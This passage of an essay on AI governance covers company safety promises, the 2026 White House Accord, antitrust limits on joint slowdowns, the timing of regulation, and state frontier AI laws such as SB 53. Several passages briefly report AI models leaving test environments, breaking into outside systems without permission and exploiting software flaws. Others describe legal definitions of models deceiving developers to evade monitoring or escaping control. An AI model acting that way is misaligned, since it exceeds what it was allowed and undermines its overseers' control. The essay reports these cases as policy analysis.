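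A company can also change its rules when they become inconvenient. Anthropic's (2026) record of its policy's versions lists several lapses from the first year. The company finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the testing interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed tests. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard to no longer require protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could manage such a theft and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards.

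Each change has a sensible explanation, and outsiders know about the changes because Anthropic published them. Some later changes added oversight. In April 2026 the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its board, the power to demand an outside review of its risk reports. But a rule does little to restrain a company that can revise it in the month it takes effect.

Companies' own explanations of their safety decisions are little help in judging their motives. A company that sincerely feared careless rivals would cite a collective action problem when it loosened a rule, but so would a company that just wanted to release faster, since no other excuse sounds as responsible. Likewise, a company that calls its model too dangerous for general release is also advertising how capable the model is, and if it is short of chips, it may have to limit access anyway. The explanations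 may still be true, but hearing them should barely change a reader's view of a company's motives, and the reader should look instead at what the company gave up.

### Promises made to the White House

When a company makes a promise to a government, at least one outside party may ask about it later. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, for instance, to have both employees and outsiders test models before release, to protect unreleased model weights, and to publish what their models could and couldn't do. Nine more companies signed over the following year.

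In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric, using only information the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

A zero here means that a company had published nothing that earned a point. It may still have guarded its weights well, and some security details are better kept secret. The study also can't show how much of the good behaviour would have happened without the commitments. But it does show that, for most of these companies, outsiders couldn't tell whether they had kept one of the most important promises, and a promise that outsiders can't check puts little pressure on anyone.

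The Trump administration's version dates from 29 September 2026. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) use that name in *AISN #83*. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives the signed document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both names refer to the same document, with the same date, signatories and four layers of control. "Super intelligence" is the administration's word for AI, so the Accord covers the models that companies are training now.

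The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. SpaceX owns xAI, and accounts from December list SpaceX instead. Amazon, Microsoft and all Chinese developers are not part of the agreement. The companies signed after a series of embarrassing incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

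For two months the Accord had no deadlines. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that a White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October. On 3 December the task force, which Faisal says Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, agreed on deadlines with the six companies.

| Layer | What the company should have | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking | Minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
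| 2 | An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | 31 December 2026 |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same controls | 31 December 2026 |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three | Board reviews in January 2027 |

The January dates come from Reuters and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Oddly, that schedule requires each company to hire its auditor a month before there is a minimum standard to audit against.

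The wording of the third layer is a bigger weakness. The auditor assesses whether the controls are operating "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company designs a filter to catch half of all attempts to get help with a pathogen, and the filter does so, an auditor who kept to the text could approve it unless the January standards set a higher bar. The four layers also don't limit how fast a company may move. In Gan's model, extra safety work lowers risk less when developers can respond by speeding up.

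Because the Accord carries no penalties, a company could also ignore its auditor. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". According to Duball, he also told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to get into such complex models, although the agreement's third layer depends on outsiders doing so.

The Accord's supporters disagreed about its purpose. Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said much the same as Amodei. According to the Accord's text, it may make sense to turn the measures into law later. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the Accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path to self-regulation that left other questions open.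 Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only liability, regulation and a change to the AI race would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of the companies' decisions.

The Accord has some advantages over the 2023 commitments. It calls for specific things that a company either has or doesn't, such as an auditor and a board committee, and officials meet the companies regularly to ask about them. The companies' promises are also easier to believe because Congress might pass a law if they break them. Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) told the firm's clients to expect lawmakers to look more closely at how developers test models before release.

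### Agreements to slow down together

None of these promises covers the speed of AI development, which only a government or the rival companies acting together could change for everyone. By September 2026, many of the developers at the White House meeting had called for the industry to pace frontier development, with Amodei the loudest, Duball writes. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business had also expressed support for slowing down, according to a lawsuit that chatbot subscribers filed against the four companies on 18 September.

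The subscribers allege that this public support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. US antitrust law, mainly the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and an agreement to produce less is one of the clearest examples. A joint slowdown closely resembles such an agreement, since companies that compete by releasing better models would be agreeing to release them later. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe structures, and the Court answered that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

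The lawsuit's obvious difficulty is that the plaintiffs must prove an agreement. Executives who express the same opinion in public haven't necessarily agreed on anything, and companies are generally allowed to lobby the government for a rule even if it would reduce competition. The legal risk grows when companies meet and agree on how long to wait.

The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, and that Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. Altman's position makes sense for talks about dangers and test methods. Companies already exchange that information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four of them founded in 2023, and this carries much less legal risk than an agreement about how fast to develop AI. Amodei is right to want permission before companies make that kind of agreement.

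In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' answers to this question in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department can tell companies by letter whether it intends to challenge a plan they describe, but that doesn't stop anyone else from suing, and the people who sued in September were customers. Only Congress could protect the companies from such suits. But an exemption wide enough to cover a slowdown might also shelter agreements on prices or on keeping new companies out, and critics already accuse the slowdown's supporters of wanting to protect their position.

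An agreement among companies to slow down would do the most to end a race, but it is also the promise they have the most trouble making lawfully, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A law that slowed every developer would avoid this problem, because a company that obeys a statute isn't making an agreement with its rivals. This is a stronger argument for government action than any complaint about the companies' sincerity.

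OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. This would be a middle ground between companies' own promises and government regulation. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies first wanted federal oversight. They now plan to start without it, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

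One model for industry self-regulation is FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, fines them and can expel them. But its power comes from the government. Federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, so an expelled firm loses its business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA. An AI company that left a voluntary body could keep selling its models. The body could still write useful standards, which a legislature might later adopt.

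### Signs that a promise binds

The most convincing sign would be a company that kept a promise at real cost while a rival didn't make the same sacrifice. For example, it might hold back a finished model for three months because its own tests fell short, and lose customers to a competitor. ASL-3 comes closest so far, because Anthropic wrote the rule in advance and then followed it at a cost, though the company describes that cost as reasonable. OpenAI's 2025 delay was short and involved a model it planned to give away.

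Before such a test arrives, outsiders can check whether they would notice a broken promise. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% of its computing power to safety research was specific, but nobody outside the company could see how much the team received. Anthropic now commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. The reviewer does not assess whether following them made its models safe.

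How easily a company can take back a promise also matters. Anthropic promises to publish changes to its policy on or before the day they take effect, so it could loosen a safeguard and, the same day, release a model that depends on the change. No developer has offered a six-month notice period, though it would be little burden to a sincere company in ordinary times and would give employees, customers and legislators time to object.

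Companies are more likely to keep a promise when breaking it has legal consequences. Consumer protection law already forbids companies from deceiving their customers, and some of the new state laws penalize companies for violating their own published frameworks. The law firm WilmerHale advises AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. This advice suggests that even voluntary promises carry legal risk. But lawyers may also persuade companies to promise less, or to replace "we will" with "we aim to".

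The Accord's first deadline will reveal little about whether companies will keep their promises, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford an auditor. The promise will be tested when an auditor reports, a week before a launch, that one of the controls doesn't work, and the board committee has to choose between delaying the launch and breaking the promise. Under the Accord, the auditor's report goes to that committee, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish it.

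## Whether to write rules now or wait

A legislature that wants to replace companies' promises with law has to decide when to do it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that there may be no good time. While a technology is young, a government can still steer it but knows too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time everyone can see the effects, "control has become costly and slow".

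Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Later generations understood both problems but struggled to fix them, because a widely used technology becomes tied to many others, and changing one means changing the rest.

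The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe is a recent version of this problem. The term also appears in *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of California's AI law for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Collingridge worried about technologies becoming entrenched, and Bengio, Singer and their colleagues also worry about rules becoming entrenched. AI is already past the stage the car had reached in 1908. By early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and Bengio and colleagues note that AI had spread faster than the personal computer did.

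Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions whose mistakes can be found quickly and undone cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that many writers cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies, such as keeping several technical options open. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can judge how much of it to buy without some ability to predict the harm. Collingridge said such prediction was impossible early on. But Croy also thinks that with most technologies, people learn something about the harm while they can still act on it. This is true of AI, since developers already test for specific dangers, though not very reliably.

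Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that can be reversed applies to laws as well as to technologies. A legislature can repeal a duty to report accidents, but nobody can take back a model's weights once a developer has published them.

### The case for waiting

People who want to wait argue that lawmakers acting now would write today's guesses into law. In March 2023 an open letter, quoted in Joshua Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Within two years several developers had passed that threshold, some with models that anyone could download. If a legislature had instead made the threshold permanent and required a licence to exceed it, the law would now cover many models that few people consider dangerous.

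The European Union's experience gives this argument some support. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment postponed those demands by a year or more, which Raposo argues mostly delayed the problem.

A second worry is that rules favour big companies. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a company needs a lawyer, a documented process and an auditor whether it has ten customers or ten million. A large company spreads that cost over more sales.

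Big companies may also help write the rules. This can lead to regulatory capture, in which a rule or regulator serves the companies it should restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. One company can gain millions from a favourable clause and will pay lobbyists to get it, while each member of the public loses too little to notice. When OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, critics suspected he wanted to keep competitors out. Regulators also depend on the industry for expertise, and there are few experts. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California Office of Emergency Services.

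The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to draft rules carefully but a poor reason to wait, because AI companies are getting richer and so have more money to spend on politics. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Capture can also produce weak rules as easily as strict ones, and waiting doesn't prevent that.

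Finally, opponents point out that existing law already covers much of the harm. Fraud is illegal whether or not the fraudster uses AI. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission announced cases against five companies over deceptive uses of AI or deceptive claims about it, without needing a new statute. One of the companies had advertised a "robot lawyer". Existing law works well when a company has deceived or injured someone who can complain, but no fraud law requires a developer to check whether its model would help someone make a pathogen. Old laws can also discourage innovation. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% when it looked as though courts might extend product liability.

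### What Europe's privacy law did to investment

The best evidence on these costs comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which passed in 2016 and took effect in May 2018. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) describes a study by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman that compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from 2014 to April 2019. After the law took effect, the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. The fall was 34% for early-stage deals, and it was larger in the first six months than in the next six.

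Measuring Europe's fall in deals relative to the United States can exaggerate the loss. If each had 100 deals a month and 12 moved from Europe to the United States, Europe would have 88 and the United States 112. Europe would have lost 12% of its deals, but its total would have fallen 21% relative to the American one. The exaggeration is probably smaller in practice, because the American market is larger and the researchers got similar results when they compared Europe with the rest of the world.

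A later study by Jia, Jin and colleagues, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (2025), separated investors by location. EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63% relative to deals in American ventures. Deals led by EU investors fell by 12.98%, which was not statistically significant. American investors also joined more deals led by European investors, so part of the change was in how they invested. Two of the four authors acknowledge support from Data Catalyst, a data policy group.

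The law also seems to have helped large companies, at least for a while. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for technology such as advertising and traffic measurement. A week after enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU, and concentration among the suppliers had risen by 17%. Websites were more likely to keep the big suppliers, and Google and Facebook gained share. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of such studies, cites the 17% as a sign that small firms lost ground. But the overall rise had disappeared by the end of 2018, and it persisted only among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

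These studies measure the GDPR's costs but not any gains in privacy. They are also a better guide to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems than to rules for frontier developers. The GDPR applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, including a start-up with three employees. A law that covers only companies training the largest models would place no obligations on a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model, though it could still affect the start-up indirectly if the developer raised prices or released models later.

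*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jia, Jin and Wagman's original paper, found a much smaller fall in investment in the two years between the law's passage and its start than after it took effect. Jia and colleagues suggest that investors were reacting partly to uncertainty. Courts hadn't yet tested the law's vaguer requirements, and large platforms that start-ups relied on announced their own plans only around the starting date. A government can reduce that kind of uncertainty by writing clearer rules, but this is harder to do early, when officials don't know exactly what to ask for.

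### Official estimates for AI

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that a supplier would spend €6,000 to €7,000 to make an average high-risk system comply, and another €3,000 to €7,500 to have it verified. The total is 5% to 9% of the price of such a system, which the Commission put at about €170,000. A study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system, the set of documented procedures that the Act requires, would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

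The second estimate supports the argument about large firms. A company that sold one system for €170,000 would spend more on setting up its procedures than it earned from the sale, while a company that sold a hundred would spend at most 2% of its sales. But many suppliers, such as makers of medical devices, already have these procedures, and most AI products aren't high-risk.

The same €330,000 would be trivial for a frontier developer, at less than half of one percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. The developer would lose far more from delaying a release, and neither of the Commission's estimates includes that loss.

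### The case for acting early

Some measures work only if they come early. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI to a pandemic, in which closing a border can keep the disease out while there are few cases and officials still know little about it. Once the disease has spread, they know much more, but closing the border achieves little. The case for strong action can therefore get weaker as the evidence improves. The comparison fits published weights and stolen models well, but it is a poor fit for a chatbot that gives bad advice, because the developer can correct or withdraw the chatbot.

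Supporters also doubt that waiting will produce the evidence. Singer and colleagues note that frontier developers hold much of the relevant expertise, and developers also decide which of their test results to publish. If a government waits for proof but doesn't require anyone to supply it, it may know little more in three years than it does now. California's disclosure law, SB 53, is partly an attempt to avoid this problem by making companies produce evidence for later laws.

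Law also changes slowly, which scholars call the "pacing problem". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes it as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. If a law takes two years to pass and another 18 months to take effect, a government that waits for a disaster before legislating is in effect choosing to have no rule for three and a half years after it.

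### Where the knowledge comes from

Economists have tried to work out when uncertainty is a reason for delay. Most of their models are about how fast society should adopt a technology, so a result that favours slow adoption is an argument for early rules.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have switched can't switch back. Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. In the paper's example, that chance starts at 20%, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without one, the estimated chance falls to about 8%.

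In one economic model, a disaster would cost a sector one to five times its output, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Under these assumptions, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the technology raises yearly growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. The better technology should spread more slowly because a disaster does more damage when the technology is more capable, and because faster growth makes a few years' delay matter less in the long run. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, a better technology should instead spread faster.

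Under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, no sector would use the technology for the first 18 years in the slower-growing case, but hundreds of millions of people already use AI, so these figures are not a reliable timetable. The reasoning is useful, though it assumes that evidence arrives with time even if nobody uses the technology.

Gans instead assumes that harm shows up only in use and that wider use reveals it sooner. If 60% of the economy adopts a harmful technology, there is a 60% chance of discovering the harm before the next decision. The answers below come from his model for an example in which full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, a harmful technology also does damage of 4 in each, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first.

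| Chance that the technology is harmful | Best first step if adoption is reversible | Best first step if it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Adopt everywhere | Adopt in about 69% of the economy |
| 30% | Adopt everywhere | Don't adopt |
| 45% | Don't adopt | Don't adopt |

At a 30% chance of harm, society expects to lose 0.2 in the first period. But it learns for certain whether the technology is harmful, and the 70% chance that it can go on to enjoy the benefit is worth 0.63 today. If society can't undo the adoption, knowing this doesn't help, and it expects to lose 0.38 over the two periods.

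Much of the argument depends on whether people learn about a harm by using the technology or by studying it, and whether they can undo the harm once they find it. Companies discover that a customer-service chatbot invents refund policies by putting it in front of customers, and they can fix it within days. If an AI system could help someone make a pathogen, learning by use would mean waiting for an outbreak, whereas a laboratory can learn something about the danger before release. That favours delaying release, but only if somebody does the testing, and Gans points out that a policy of delay needs other measures to ensure that they do.

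Acemoglu and Lensman make a compatible recommendation. A government that can't set a separate tax for each sector can still do better than no regulation by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough and leaving the other sectors alone. They also accept that society might learn from early use, and that faster adoption could be right if other rules prevented misuse.

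*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning at once. In its model, a company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to gamble, because it gains more than society does from success or suffers less from harm. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology may advance in each period and revising the cap as it learns more. If the company goes slower than the cap, it has probably seen a reason for caution, and society, which is less willing to gamble, benefits too.

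This result answers the objection that regulators must first understand a technology as well as its makers do. But it assumes that the regulator can measure how far the technology has advanced and can move the cap without a new law each time.

The value of a delay also depends on what safety researchers do with it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion to Gan's model of the AI race, describes a regulator that promises both to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to limit the delay to 12 months. Safety research must then reduce the danger of the final model by a factor of 57. Gan estimates that this would take at least 17 months with all of a company's computing power, and the rules allow 30 months of development in total. If the research is only half as productive as he estimates, no rule can keep both promises. Like the figures in his race model, his estimate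 of productivity rests on the AI Futures Project's judgments, and nobody has measured it. A legislature that writes both limits into law today may therefore be promising something impossible.

### Eighteen months and six doublings

Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply for 18 months, and how much AI could change in that time depends on what one measures. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by a group of 24 human experts. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

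Eighteen months is six doublings, or a 64-fold increase. If legislators passed a law on the day this measure reached a level that worried them, models would be at 64 times that level when the law took effect. To have the law ready in time, they would have to pass it when models were at less than 2% of that level and the danger would look remote, which is an example of Collingridge's dilemma.

One trend is weak evidence, though. This one covers less than a year, or three to four doublings, so projecting six more assumes that it will continue for longer than it has been observed. That 64-fold gain would make models about 150 times as efficient as the best human attempts, which may be impossible, since even a perfectly chosen experiment needs some computing power. Another measure, the length of programming tasks that AI agents can complete, would grow only about fivefold over the same period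 at its recent pace. Choosing experiments well also isn't dangerous in itself, though it could speed up the development of dangerous models.

Supporters of writing rules now can cite the trend to argue that a legislature has to start before the danger is obvious, and opponents can cite it to argue that a law drafted for today's models will govern very different ones. Each side is right about some kinds of rules. A pass mark on a particular test would probably be useless after six doublings, but a duty to hire an outside auditor or report a serious accident would not.

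### California's vetoed bill

California faced this choice in 2024 with SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill to regulate models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that caused mass deaths or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm. It would also have required yearly outside audits from January 2026 and a report to the state within 72 hours of a safety incident, and the attorney general could have sued developers.

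OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which is evidence against the claim that large companies were using it to shut out small ones. After the legislature accepted some of its amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its model in a risky setting. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules with a better basis in evidence, and he asked a group of experts to help. They published their report in June 2025, and Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator,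 on 29 September 2025.

Events since then support part of Newsom's reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones on many tests. By the company's account, the final training run of its base model cost about $6 million, so SB 1047 would not have covered it. But a gap in coverage is a reason to widen a law, and the largest developers are still usually the first to build models with dangerous abilities.

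The fear that the bill would lock in bad practices seems less justified in hindsight. Apart from its cost and computing thresholds, it specified few technical measures and let each developer write its own plan. The outside audits it required have since become ordinary enough that six companies agreed to them in the White House Accord, though the Accord's deadline is almost a year later than the bill's.

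The risks that critics of SB 1047 called speculative have also become more concrete. Singer and colleagues write that since SB 53 passed, AI models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. SB 1047 might not have prevented any of these incidents. None of the intrusions that companies disclosed in 2026 came near its $500 million threshold, and a developer could have tested its model carefully and still missed the problem. But the bill would probably have required the companies to report some of the incidents to the state within three days, and an outside auditor would have been checking their safety plans that year.

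## Requiring companies to disclose their safety practices

SB 53, which became law exactly a year after the veto of SB 1047, omits the earlier bill's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A developer decides how to test its models and how much risk to accept. It then has to publish those decisions, follow them, and report serious safety incidents to the state. An analysis for a California Assembly committee calls this a "light-touch approach".

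Legislators choose disclosure laws when they can't yet say what good practice is. To set a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, they would have to choose the tasks, decide how skilled the participants should be, and set a pass mark. Anthropic's experience suggests that even a long laboratory trial may not give a clear answer. Under a disclosure law, legislators only have to know which topics a serious safety policy should cover. Each developer explains how it handles those topics, and anyone can compare its approach with its rivals'.

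The experts Governor Newsom consulted after the veto recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Singer and colleagues explain that the state trusts companies to design their own practices, while public bodies check whether the companies' claims are true. The experts also wanted companies to report harmful events, according to National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025). SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 to reduce opposition, according to a later California Assembly analysis.

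### The duties in SB 53

The main duty falls on large frontier developers, which the law defines by computing power and revenue. Each must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, gives the definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model has to do one of three things:

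- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision
- escape the control of its developer or user

A chatbot that gave thousands of people slightly bad medical advice would fall outside this definition, however much harm it did in total.

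The framework covers ten subjects. A developer must explain how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what protections it then applies, and how it reviews those decisions and protections before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. It must also describe how it uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights, and handles the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. The statute sets no minimum for any of this. A developer would comply whether it promised extra protections once a model doubles a novice's chance of making a pathogen or only once most novices succeed.

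A developer must review its framework every year and may change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic has made a stricter promise to publish changes by the day they take effect.

A developer must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. A smaller frontier developer only has to give basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. A large one must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how involved outside evaluators were. Developers can publish the report at the same time as they release the model, so nobody outside the company has to see it beforehand. They may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of information they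 removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

Release reports don't cover models that a company is still using only internally. Large developers therefore send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. The ban could apply to a blog post or an interview, because it is not limited to the documents the law requires.

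A developer that discovers a "critical safety incident" must report it to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents.

| Critical safety incident | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights | Death or injury results |
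| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or injury results |
| A catastrophic risk comes about | Harm results |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

This definition is narrow. If spies copied the weights of a frontier model and nobody was hurt, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft. Nor would it require reports of many intrusions like the one in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. If an intrusion injures nobody and does far less than $1 billion of damage, the developer probably has to report it only if the model also deceived the developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Singer and colleagues write that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information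 about serious incidents, and broadening this definition would be an obvious first step.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Because a developer writes its own framework and reports, an employee may be the only person who can tell the state that these documents are wrong. The law's chaptered text, reproduced in *SB 53* (2025) by the bill-tracking service GovBuddy, bars a frontier developer from punishing employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The developer also may not use contracts to prevent such reports. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company, such as their own managers.

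If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. They must share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter, but no report goes to an officer or director accused in it.

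SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A chip engineer who overhears that a colleague faked a safety test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists.

### Where New York and Illinois differ

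New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. The final version, which she signed in March 2026, copies much of the text of California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, compares the two laws.

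Illinois followed in July. The table's dates for Illinois come from *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), an article by lawyers at Skadden.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Law takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
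| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Its own whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |

In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident happened, so it can't wait until it has finished investigating. A developer whose model operates in all three states will in practice have to meet this deadline from January 2027, whatever California allows. An early report will contain less information, but developers may amend it.

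California requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, whereas New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each one. New York's new office can also write regulations, including further reporting and publication requirements, so the state can ask for more without passing another statute if the first frameworks are vague.

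Both states also require large developers to file a statement, with details such as points of contact, before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there. Illinois requires a yearly independent audit as well, starting in 2028. An earlier version of its bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, would also have required large developers to publish their release summaries in a machine-readable format, which would have made companies easier to compare.

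Other states may follow. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of a consensus that developers should have to adopt and publish safety frameworks, citing bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three laws.

### What companies have published

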